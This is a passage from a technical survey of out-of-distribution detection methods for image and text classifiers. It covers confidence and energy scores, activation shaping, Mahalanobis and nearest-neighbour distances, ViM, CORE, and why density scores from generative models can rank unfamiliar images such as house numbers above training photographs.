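In that outermost region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the logit with the highest rate eventually exceeds the others by a growing margin. Suppose there are two classes, with logits 0.3α and 0.1α. The gap is 0.2α, so the leading class has a probability of 0.73 at α = 5, 0.98 at α = 20 and 0.99995 at α = 50. Dividing the logits by a temperature T only delays this, because the gap divided by T still grows without limit.

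The theorem requires that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in a region, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain for a normally trained network. "Almost every direction" excludes directions in which classes tie exactly for the highest rate. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with average or max pooling. It also holds for leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero.

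Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique applied to the classifier's output can identify these inputs. This is right for any score based on the class probabilities, including entropy and ODIN, but slightly too strong for the maximum logit and the energy score. Both scores rise without limit if the leading logit is increasing, but fall without limit if all the logits are decreasing. Either can happen, so these scores can identify such inputs in some directions but not others.

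A more practical limitation is that the theorem assumes unbounded inputs, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested how much this matters by scaling up images of random noise until the classifier was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images fell outside the permitted range, but after the researchers projected them back into it, the digit classifier was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of them, and the CIFAR-10 classifier on 99.9%.

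Noise without this scaling was less of a problem. The CIFAR-10 classifier had an average confidence of 0.83 on smoothed noise and 0.95 on its own test images, and the AUROC was 0.83. When the researchers altered the noise to maximise confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AUROC fell to 0.035. The altered images looked nothing like photographs, but the classifier gave nearly all of them higher confidence than it gave real photographs.

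This behaviour comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data. Each logit in such a network is a sum of contributions from the training examples, and each contribution shrinks as the input moves away from that example. Confidence therefore also measures distance from the training data, unlike in a ReLU network.

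### Uncertain label or unfamiliar input

Confidence can also mislead for ordinary photographs, because uncertainty about the label differs from uncertainty about whether the input is OOD. A photograph of a cat and a dog together is ID for a cat-and-dog classifier, but confidence may be low because there is no single correct label. The airplane labelled "dog" is OOD, yet the classifier's confidence is high.

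Li and colleagues tested both kinds of mismatch on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Many of its images show objects from several classes, and human annotators had recorded every label that applied. They used these multi-label images as the ID inputs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. The scores barely separated the two sets, with an AUROC of only around 0.6 for classifiers ranging from small convolutional networks to a large vision transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data.

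Conversely, on the "striped" class of a collection of textures, every logit-based score performed close to chance, because classifiers were about as confident on stripes as on ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues also trained a small network to tell cars from trucks and showed it dogs. It confidently labelled many of them "truck", and its confidence on dogs was almost indistinguishable from that on real trucks.

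They then measured FPR95 for 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist. The maximum probability missed 66.5% of OOD inputs on average, and the maximum logit, energy score and entropy each missed over 60%.

These averages combine different results for far and near OOD inputs. Using the maximum logit instead of the maximum probability reduced the miss rate on textures for all 14 classifiers, but increased it on ImageNet-OOD for most of them. For a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the miss rate fell from 66.2% to 54.4% on textures and rose from 77.4% to 80.4% on ImageNet-OOD. The overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, therefore seems to help with images that don't look like photographs of objects, but much less with ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects.

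Li and colleagues found high miss rates in language too. They used a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual cut-off, every score accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. This is weaker evidence than the ImageNet results, because SNLI uses the same three labels and only the inputs differ (a covariate shift). A model that can still label these pairs correctly has good reason to be confident. The scores also accepted 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset, where the task itself is different.

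Confidence scores can still help find mistakes on ID inputs, and switching to a better OOD detector may make those mistakes harder to find. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) cites a finding by Xia and Bouganis that many detectors that beat the maximum probability on OOD inputs are worse at separating correct from incorrect answers on ID inputs. The sled dog shows why. Its energy score is high because the image is familiar, but the classifier is only 73% sure that it is a husky. Flagging it may make sense if the system abstains to avoid mistakes, but not if it abstains only on OOD inputs.

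### Changing the features before scoring

Another group of methods alters the feature vector from which the classifier computes the logits, but keeps the score's formula the same. Researchers often call the values in this vector activations, and the methods activation shaping. The last layer then computes new logits from the altered vector, and the detector typically takes their energy score.

Guglielmo and Masana (2026) compare the main versions with one of their own in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*. In the table, r is the sum of all the values in the feature vector divided by the sum of the largest ones, those above a chosen percentile.

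| Method | Change before scoring |
|---|---|
| ReAct | Reduces every value above a fixed cap to the cap |
| ASH-P | Sets all but the largest values to zero |
| ASH-S | Sets all but the largest values to zero and multiplies the rest by e^r |
| SCALE | Multiplies every value by e^r |
| DICE | Removes all but the most influential weights between features and logits |
| Ranked activation shift | Replaces each value with the ID average for its rank |

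OOD inputs often produce a few abnormally large activations, which inflate the logits. ReAct therefore caps activations at a percentile of their values on ID data. The theory behind SCALE assumes that the ratio of the activations' mean to their spread is higher on ID inputs than on OOD inputs. Guglielmo and Masana tested this assumption in four standard benchmark set-ups and found that it failed in three.

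Scaling can also fail when activations are negative, as they can be in many recent networks. The multiplier is e^r, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. If the features are (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) and the top two count as largest, r is 5/4 and the multiplier is about 3.5. With non-negative features, r is never below 1, so the multiplier always enlarges the vector. But if the features are (3, 1, −2, −2.5), the total is −0.5, r is −0.125 and the multiplier shrinks the vector to 88% of its size. On ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network with negative activations, ASH-S had an AUROC of 0.27, so it usually ranked OOD inputs above ID ones.

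Ranked activation shift replaces an input's activations with values from a reference profile instead of summing or capping the activations. The detector builds this profile once by sorting each ID example's feature vector by size, then averaging the largest values across examples, the second-largest values, and so on. When a new input arrives, the detector replaces its largest activation with the first value in the profile, its second-largest with the second, and so on, leaving each replacement in the original position.

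Suppose the profile is (3.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.1) and a new input has the features (0.2, 6.0, 1.0, 0.0). The second feature is the largest, so it becomes 3.0. The third becomes 1.5, the first becomes 0.5 and the last becomes 0.1, which gives (0.5, 3.0, 1.5, 0.1). An input with the flatter features (0.9, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8) gets the same vector, because its features are in the same order. The score therefore depends only on the order of the activations, not on their sizes.

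Guglielmo and Masana tested ranked activation shift with the energy score on eight combinations of dataset and network. It had a lower FPR95 than every other method in the table in seven of the eight, and a lower FPR95 than the plain energy score in all eight. On ConvNeXt-B, FPR95 fell from 93.3% to 45.3%. They describe their method as the best in all but one combination, but by AUROC it was best in only five. It also trailed AdaSCALE, a refinement of SCALE that needs more computation, on AUROC in seven of the eight. Ranked activation shift has no settings to tune, whereas its competitors had the advantage of settings tuned on OOD data. It needs only a few ID examples for the profile and barely changes the classifier's accuracy.

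The improvement comes from reducing the spread of scores within each group. With the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation of the energy scores fell from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID inputs and from an average of 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD inputs. The two groups overlapped less, even though the gap between their mean scores narrowed from 4.85 to 4.39, and the AUROC rose by 2.9 percentage points on average.

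Guglielmo and Masana also tried moving activations in one direction only, to see whether ReAct's focus on large activations was justified. Lowering those above the profile and raising those below it each improved the average AUROC on all four main benchmarks. The full method did better than either on three. But on CIFAR-10 it gained only 0.2 points, compared with 1.5 from lowering alone, and it reduced the AUROC by 2.0 points on handwritten digits and 3.0 on house numbers. For those images, the sizes of the activations evidently held information that their order did not.

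## Scores from distance to the training data

A distance score compares an input's feature vector directly with those of the training examples. The designer has to choose what to measure the distance to and how much to weight differences in each direction. The best choice depends on the out-of-distribution inputs.

### The Mahalanobis score

The Mahalanobis distance is an old statistical measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of data, in units of the cloud's spread. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used it to build a post-hoc detector in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*.

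The detector first computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c. It then computes a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the training features vary around their class means and how they vary together. All classes share this matrix. For a new input with feature vector z, the squared distance to class c is

(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c).

The plausibility score is the negative of the distance to the nearest class.

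The Σ⁻¹ in the middle has the same effect as "whitening" the features, which means rotating the axes until the features are uncorrelated and then dividing each by its standard deviation. Suppose there are only two features, already uncorrelated. Cats are centred on (0, 0) and dogs on (6, 0), and both classes have a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second. An unusual cat has the features (−4, 0) and an airplane has (0, 2). The airplane is closer to the average cat in ordinary distance. Whitening moves the unusual cat to (−2, 0) and the airplane to (0, 4), so their squared distances from the average cat become 4 and 16, and the airplane is now less plausible.

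Lee and colleagues start from the known result that if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance, the class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. They suggest that the features of a softmax classifier might therefore be Gaussian, in which case the squared distance gives the log density for the nearest class, up to a constant and a factor of −2. But a softmax classifier is also compatible with many feature distributions that are far from Gaussian, because multiplying every class density by the same function of the features leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

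The method also became known for results from an extended version of the score. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the OOD inputs, the plain score had an FPR95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for the maximum probability and 13.5% for ODIN. Lee and colleagues reached 3.6% by altering each image as ODIN does and adding up weighted scores from several layers of the network. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) points out that most later work uses only the last feature vector.

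### A shift lost among many directions

The Mahalanobis distance adds up contributions from every direction, including those in which ID and OOD inputs do not differ. Suppose there is one class, its features are Gaussian, and the detector knows their mean and covariance exactly. For an ID input, each of the d directions after whitening contributes the square of a standard normal variable, so the squared distance has mean d and standard deviation √(2d).

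Suppose the OOD inputs differ from the training data only by a shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction. A detector that used only that direction would have an AUROC of 0.9996. The shift adds 25 to the average squared distance regardless of the number of directions, but the spread of the ID squared distances grows with that number.

| Directions | Standard deviation of ID squared distance | AUROC, shift of 5 in one direction | AUROC, shift of 0.5 in every direction |
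|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 768 | 39.2 | 0.67 | 0.999 |

Suppose a shift raises the mean squared Mahalanobis distance by 25. With 768 dimensions, a common size for the feature vector of a vision transformer, that increase is less than two-thirds of the standard deviation of the squared distance among in-distribution (ID) inputs. A detector whose cut-off accepts 95% of ID inputs then misses 84% of the shifted ones. With 10 dimensions, it misses fewer than 5%.

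People often attribute such failures to the "concentration" of distances in high dimensions. Kevin Beyer, Jonathan Goldstein, Raghu Ramakrishnan and Uri Shaft proved the standard result in *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* (1999). It concerns a fixed number of data points, drawn independently from the same distribution, and a query point drawn independently of them. Let D be the distance from the query to a data point and p any fixed positive power. If the variance of D^p/E[D^p] tends to zero as the number of dimensions grows, then for any ε > 0, the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far from the query as the nearest tends to one.

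Whitened Gaussian features meet the condition, since for p = 2 the variance is 2/d. Real feature vectors may not, because the condition can fail when the data form tight clusters or when a few underlying quantities determine all the features. A trained classifier's features have both properties to some degree.

Even when distances concentrate, detection can get easier with dimension, as the last column of the table shows. A shift of half a standard deviation in every direction adds 0.25d to the squared distance, while the spread grows only with the square root of d. High dimension is harmful when the OOD inputs differ in only a few directions and those directions are not known in advance.

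### Subtracting what the classes share

In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found this kind of dilution in a real network. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the OOD dataset and examined each direction separately. The two datasets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. They looked alike in the remaining directions, which still made up much of the total distance, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

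The proposed remedy, the relative Mahalanobis distance, requires fitting one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the class labels. The detector subtracts the squared distance to this overall Gaussian from the squared distance to each class, and again takes the smallest result. A direction in which every class has the same mean contributes equally to both distances, so its contributions cancel. In the CIFAR-100 test, the AUROC rose to 0.81. In a simulation with only one informative direction, it rose from 0.83 to 1.

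Adding a fox halfway between the two classes in the two-feature example shows a drawback of the cancellation. The example assumes equal numbers of cats and dogs, so the overall Gaussian has mean (3, 0) and variances 13 and 0.25. In all three distance columns, a larger number means a less plausible input.

| Input | Features | Ordinary distance to nearest mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Relative distance |
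|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual cat | (−4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 0.23 |
| Fox | (3, 0) | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Airplane | (0, 2) | 2 | 16 | −0.69 |

The plain Mahalanobis distance detects the airplane but ranks the fox as more plausible than the cat. The relative distance detects the fox but ranks the airplane as the most plausible of the three inputs. Cats and dogs do not differ in the second feature, so the subtraction removes the 16 that this feature added to the airplane's plain distance.

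Ren and colleagues describe their score as a likelihood ratio in which the overall Gaussian stands in for the OOD distribution. This Gaussian places OOD inputs among and between the training classes, so it suits near OOD inputs like the fox but poorly models inputs that depart from the training data in some direction all the classes share.

The relative distance improved most on the plain distance in networks that had not been fine-tuned on the ID classes. With a vision transformer pre-trained on other data, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 0.67 to 0.80. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 0.94 and the relative distance 0.93. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. But as a classifier of bacterial DNA improved during training from 82% to 86% test accuracy, the plain distance's AUROC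 fell from 0.66 to 0.53, while the relative distance's AUROC rose and then settled.

### The length of the feature vector

Müller and Hein traced other failures to the Gaussian assumption. If a class followed a Gaussian in about a thousand dimensions, its feature vectors would all have nearly the same length, for the same reason that squared distances would be nearly equal. In SwinV2-B, a transformer with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

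Variation in the length of feature vectors distorts the score. The detector rated inputs with short feature vectors as plausible whether they were ID or OOD, and many of the OOD images had short ones. Images of a single colour, such as plain black, are an extreme case because they produce only weak activations. The variation in length also makes the shared covariance matrix too wide for classes that vary little and too narrow for classes that vary a lot.

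Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, so only the vector's direction affects the score. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8). The detector then estimates the class means and covariance from the normalized vectors, and it normalizes each new input's feature vector in the same way.

In SwinV2-B, normalisation reduced a measure of how far the variances of individual classes departed from the shared one from 0.26 to 0.12. FPR95 fell from 58.2% to 31.3% on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs that its makers had checked to be free of ImageNet classes. Across 44 ImageNet models and five OOD datasets, average FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with simple synthetic images. With one of the transformers, the plain Mahalanobis score missed at least 10% of the images in 14 of the tests, while the normalised score did so in none.

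Normalisation made detection worse for three of the 44 models. Two were vision transformers trained with a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation, and their feature lengths were already close to those expected under a Gaussian. FPR95 rose from 25.7% to 28.3% for one and from 21.0% to 23.9% for the other. There was no distortion to correct, so dividing by the length presumably only discarded some information.

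### When the geometry suits the score

Designers of detectors would like to predict, from ID data alone, whether the Mahalanobis score will work on a given network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, looked for properties of the features that predict this. Classification accuracy did not predict it, and networks whose accuracy differed by more than ten points often detected OOD inputs equally well.

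Their analysis splits the squared distance into two factors. "Size" is the ordinary squared distance from the class mean. "Stretch" depends only on the direction of the deviation, and is large when the training features vary little in that direction. In the two-feature example, the unusual cat has size 16 and stretch 1/4, so its squared distance is 4. The airplane has size 4 and stretch 4, so its squared distance is 16.

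If the variances of the features differ widely between directions, a modest change of direction can change the stretch greatly. ID scores then spread out and overlap more with OOD scores. Janiak and colleagues measure this unevenness by sorting the within-class variances from largest to smallest and fitting a line to their logarithms; a steeper slope means a less even spread. They multiply this measure by the local intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary around a typical point. They estimate the dimensionality from the distances between a point and its 50 nearest neighbours. Across models, the Mahalanobis score and its variants worked better when the product was low. A flatter spread of variances can therefore compensate for features that vary in many local directions.

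They also made normalisation adjustable by dividing each feature vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β varied widely between networks and OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative. To choose β without OOD data, they plotted the product against β for each network and picked the most pronounced turning point.

This rule is hard to justify except by its results. The turning point is often a peak, although low values of the product went with better detection when Janiak and colleagues compared different networks. They acknowledge that the pattern across networks need not hold within one. Detection improved slightly, with an average FPR95 over 12 transformers of 37.2% without normalisation, 36.0% with β = 1 and 35.3% with the chosen β.

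### Nearest neighbours

A detector can avoid the Gaussian assumption by measuring the distance to individual training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) normalises all feature vectors to length one, finds the k-th closest training example to the new input, and uses the negative of that distance as the plausibility score. For two vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score ranks inputs by their angle to the k-th closest example. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from giving a strange input a high plausibility score. However, the detector has to store the training feature vectors and search through them.

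The method does not model the shape of a class, but it treats all directions alike, so it is still subject to dilution. It also has its own weakness, hubness, in which a few data points in high dimensions can become the nearest neighbours of a very large number of others. An OOD input near one of these hubs looks deceptively close to the training data.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, attribute some of the method's failures to hubness. On ImageNet, they report an average AUROC of 0.84 with the transformer Swin-B but 0.45 with another transformer, ViT-B/16. The two models' feature vectors have similar numbers of dimensions, so dimensionality alone cannot explain the gap.

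### The residual in ViM

*ViM* (2022) measures distance to a flat surface instead of to a class or an example. According to *In or Out?* (2023), the method assumes that meaningful ID features lie in a space of relatively few dimensions, while OOD features also have components outside it.

The detector shifts the origin of the feature space so that the classifier's constant terms drop out of the logits. It then finds the directions along which the training features vary most around this origin. These directions span the principal subspace. The detector splits a new input's feature vector into a part inside this subspace and a part perpendicular to it, called the residual. It ranks inputs with longer residuals as less plausible.

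ViM combines this length with the logits by treating it as evidence for an extra class. The extra logit is α times the length of the residual. In the version that *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) sets out, α is the average largest logit on ID data divided by the average residual length, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones. The detector applies softmax to all the logits and flags the input if the extra class has a high probability. That probability equals

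1 / (1 + e^(E − α‖r‖)),

where E is the energy score and ‖r‖ the length of the residual. ViM therefore ranks inputs by their energy score minus a penalty for leaving the subspace.

A photograph of a wolf could get the same logits as the sled dog, (10, 9, 0), and therefore the same energy score of 10.3. No confidence score could then separate the two. If α is 4 and the residuals have lengths 2 for the sled dog and 4 for the wolf, the extra logits are 8 and 16. The extra class then gets a probability of 0.09 for the sled dog and more than 0.99 for the wolf.

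The residual ignores the high-variance directions, so how well it works depends on the OOD inputs. In *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, Lee and Kang (2026) studied how scores change with the choice of training examples. They found that far OOD inputs tend to lie along directions in which training features vary little, which favours ViM. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, a near OOD task, Ren and colleagues found the useful differences in the 120 directions with the most variance, which a residual could easily leave out.

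### How much of the error comes from the features

Li and colleagues tried to separate errors caused by a poor choice of distance from errors that the features make unavoidable. They used two convolutional networks and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist photographs as the OOD datasets. For each pair of network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier to tell ID from OOD feature vectors and tested it on held-out examples. A real detector could not be trained this way, because it would need the OOD inputs in advance. They called the classifier an "oracle" and counted 1 minus its AUROC as irreducible error.

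The oracle made substantial errors on the harder datasets, but "irreducible" is too strong a word for them, because a curved boundary might remove some of them. The oracle is a linear classifier, so it can only split the feature space with a flat boundary, and Li and colleagues themselves call it a proxy for the best possible detector. In the earlier brightness example, OOD photographs clustered tightly around the ID mean. No linear rule could beat an AUROC of 0.50 there, but ranking by distance from the mean gave 0.94.

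Next they estimated how much uninformative directions worsen the Mahalanobis score's performance. They computed principal components, the directions of greatest variance, from the ID and OOD features together and kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the score and the oracle.

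The selected directions did not carry over from one OOD dataset to another. With the smaller transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but worsened it on textures and iNaturalist. The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are also designed to reduce the influence of unhelpful directions, but they have to identify those directions from ID data.

Distance scores can fail when the features lack the information needed to distinguish new inputs from the training data. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then tested it on images of dogs. The feature vectors of dogs largely overlapped with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

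In a comparison by Li and colleagues, larger networks with broader training learned more of the missing features, but the improvement was slow. The twelve models differed in size and kind of pre-training, and the largest was a vision transformer trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from images without labels. Even for that model, the oracle's error in separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was above 5%. The best of six standard scores did worse than the oracle on every model, and selecting directions with the help of OOD data recovered much of the difference. Scale therefore reduces the overlap between ID and OOD features, but the detector still has to find the directions that separate them.

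### Scoring confidence and the residual separately

*CORE*, the source of the nearest-neighbour results above, starts from the idea that a feature vector mixes information about how confident the classifier is with information about whether the input resembles the predicted class. It splits the vector into a part parallel to the predicted class's weight vector, which determines that class's logit, and a residual perpendicular to it. CORE's residual depends on the predicted class and its score uses the residual's direction, whereas ViM computes one residual for all classes and uses its length.

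Yang, Kim and Bahk observed that the residuals of training images in the same class tend to point the same way. They average these residuals to get a typical direction for each class, using only about 13 images per class on ImageNet. A new input's membership score is the cosine of the angle between its residual and the typical direction for its predicted class.

Suppose the class has the weight vector (1, 0, 0) and the typical residual direction (0, 0.6, 0.8). Inputs with the features (3, 1, 2) and (3, 2, −1) both get a logit of 3. Their residuals, (0, 1, 2) and (0, 2, −1), have the same length, but their cosines with the typical direction are 0.98 and 0.18, so only the first input looks like a member of the class.

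CORE standardises the membership and energy scores using their means and standard deviations on ID data, then adds them. Yang, Kim and Bahk argue that the two scores fail roughly independently because they come from perpendicular parts of the feature vector. But perpendicular parts can still be statistically related, and the two scores had correlations of 0.30 to 0.40. The separation is also incomplete, because the residual affects the logits of the other classes, which the energy score includes.

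The sum can miss an input with one abnormal score, although they also describe it as flagging an input if either score is abnormal. For example, an input 2 standard deviations below average on membership and 3 above on energy has a total of 1, which is higher than an average ID input's total.

Even so, CORE had the highest average AUROC across the five combinations of network and training set tested, 0.849 against 0.836 for Mahalanobis++, and ranked first in three of them. It recovers information that the classifier's last layer ignores, so it works only if the feature vector contains that information.

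## Density scores and why their order can reverse

A density score comes from a separate model of the training data, so it does not depend on the features a classifier found useful. It can still rank unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, which makes it less reliable than it looks for spotting an airplane among cats and dogs. Several kinds of model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles give higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs they learned from.

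### How generative models assign a density

Density scores come from generative models, which learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. A normalising flow is a generative model built from a reversible neural network f. The network turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length, and training adjusts f until the lists for the training images look like draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. To generate an image, the model draws a random z and runs the network backwards. The density of an image is

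log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The first term is the log density of the Gaussian at z. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches the space around x. If f doubles distances in one direction and leaves the others unchanged, it maps the images near x to a region around z with twice the volume, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

Glow, a widely used flow, keeps the volume term easy to compute by working in layers. Each coupling layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged, feeds them to a small neural network, and uses the output to scale and shift the other half. Since the unchanged half is still available afterwards, the same network can be used to undo the step. Each layer adds the sum of the logs of its scale factors to the volume term. For example, a layer that triples one number and halves another adds log 3 − log 2, or 0.41.

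Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN process an image one value at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible value given the previous values, and the probability of the image is the product of the probabilities assigned to its actual values. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and it only approximates the image's likelihood.

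A diffusion model learns to remove noise by training a network to predict the Gaussian noise mixed into each example. The training objective yields only a lower bound on the log density, but the network's predictions also define a smooth path from any input to a point in pure noise. The log density of the input is the Gaussian log density at the end of the path plus a running total of how fast neighbouring paths spread apart. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) approximates this total in 50 steps. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a continuous normalising flow, which learns such a path directly.

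### House numbers that outrank photographs

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They also trained Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing, and tested it on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

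| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images of a single colour | 0.589 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | Handwritten digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap of 1.075 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave images of house numbers a geometric mean density about 2^3,300 times that of CIFAR-10 images.

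The whole distribution of house-number scores had shifted upwards, so the gap was not caused by a few odd images. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal, as did Glow when trained on faces or ImageNet and tested on house numbers. But the reversal ran in only one direction. A model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images lower densities, which is the order a detector needs.

More recent models still have this problem. Bomatter and colleagues found that a continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.105 against house numbers, far below chance. When the datasets were swapped, the AUROC was 0.980.

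### Testing the explanations

Nalisnick and colleagues split Glow's log density into a Gaussian term and a volume term. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for the photographs, but the volume term was higher by enough to make the total higher for house numbers. They then built a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every image. House numbers still scored higher, so the volume term cannot be the whole cause of the reversal.

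The explanation they settled on is that house numbers lie inside the CIFAR-10 distribution, with roughly the same average pixel values but less variation. Suppose both datasets have mean x₀, and approximate the log density near x₀ by a quadratic. The average log density of the house numbers then exceeds that of the photographs by about

½ Tr[H(Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log density at x₀ and each Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix. Around a peak the log density curves downwards, which makes H negative. The difference in variances is negative too, so the result is positive.

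For the constant-volume flow, the expression reduces to a weighted sum over the three colour channels. The variances, summed over all pixels, are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for the house numbers. The weights are squares, so they cannot be negative whatever the network has learned. Because house numbers have the smaller variance in every channel, they should have the higher density whichever of the two datasets the flow was trained on, which matches the one-way pattern. In the earlier brightness example, the OOD photographs were likewise clustered tightly around the ID mean.

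The theory also predicts that moving every pixel towards mid-grey should raise an image's density, and it did for both datasets. But Nalisnick and colleagues call the quadratic approximation crude, and the result about signs covers only constant-volume flows, so the results for ordinary Glow and PixelCNN need some further explanation.

One possible explanation for the reversal is that the density mostly reflects fine detail. Smooth areas are easy to predict from pixel to pixel, whatever the image shows. Bomatter and colleagues found that their own flow ranked simple images with plain backgrounds highest, and they credit Serrà and colleagues with finding a strong correlation between an image's likelihood and its compressed file size. Lower variance and lower complexity often occur together, and a single-colour image is the extreme case of both.

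Artificially damaged images help to separate the two. Bomatter and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 model on copies of its test images, damaged in 19 different ways. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.19 for reduced contrast and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, so these copies usually scored as more plausible than the originals. Reducing contrast directly lowers the variance. Blur mainly removes fine detail and leaves large light and dark areas in place, so variance is probably not the only factor. Added Gaussian noise had the opposite effect, with an AUROC of 1.00. The copies show the same objects as the originals, so low-level statistics alone can move an image up or down the whole ranking.

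Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath instead attribute the failures to estimation error, meaning that the trained model's density differs from the true one. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that this conclusion assumes ID and OOD inputs never overlap. If the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs could not produce a house number, the true density of house-number images would be zero, and any model that ranked them highly would be wrong. But even slight Gaussian noise in the photographs would give every image a nonzero density, and the argument would no longer hold.

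The reversal is unlikely to come from errors that vary between training runs. Nalisnick and colleagues averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models and got nearly the same reversal. WAIC, a method that relies on such variation, subtracts the variance of the log-likelihoods across several models from their mean. Bomatter and colleagues found about the same variance for photographs and house numbers, and WAIC's AUROC was only 0.332.

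Averaging would not remove an error shared by all models of one design, and some evidence suggests that design matters. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained three models on FashionMNIST and tested them on pictures of letters. The VAE's likelihoods separated the letters from the clothing almost completely, while PixelCNN's likelihoods for the two overlapped almost perfectly. The data were the same for both models, so the variance or complexity of the images cannot fully explain the likelihoods.

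### High density where samples never fall

The order could also reverse with a perfect model, because in high dimensions the region of highest density may contain almost none of the probability.

In a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, the log density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. The log density is therefore 500 higher at the centre than at radius √1000, about 31.6. But the squared distance of a random sample from the centre has mean 1,000 and standard deviation 45, so distances again concentrate, and nearly all samples lie between radius 29.5 and 33.7.

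A region can have high density but produce almost no samples because its volume is so small. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, halving the radius from 31.6 to 15.8 multiplies the density by e^375 but divides the volume of a thin shell at that radius by 2^999, or about e^692, so samples are far less likely to fall there. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for why Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave house numbers a high density even though its samples never looked like them.

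They proposed to accept inputs from the model's typical set instead of those with the highest density. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples. A point is typical if its −log p(x) is within some tolerance ε of H. For the standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this condition is

½ |d − r²| ≤ ε,

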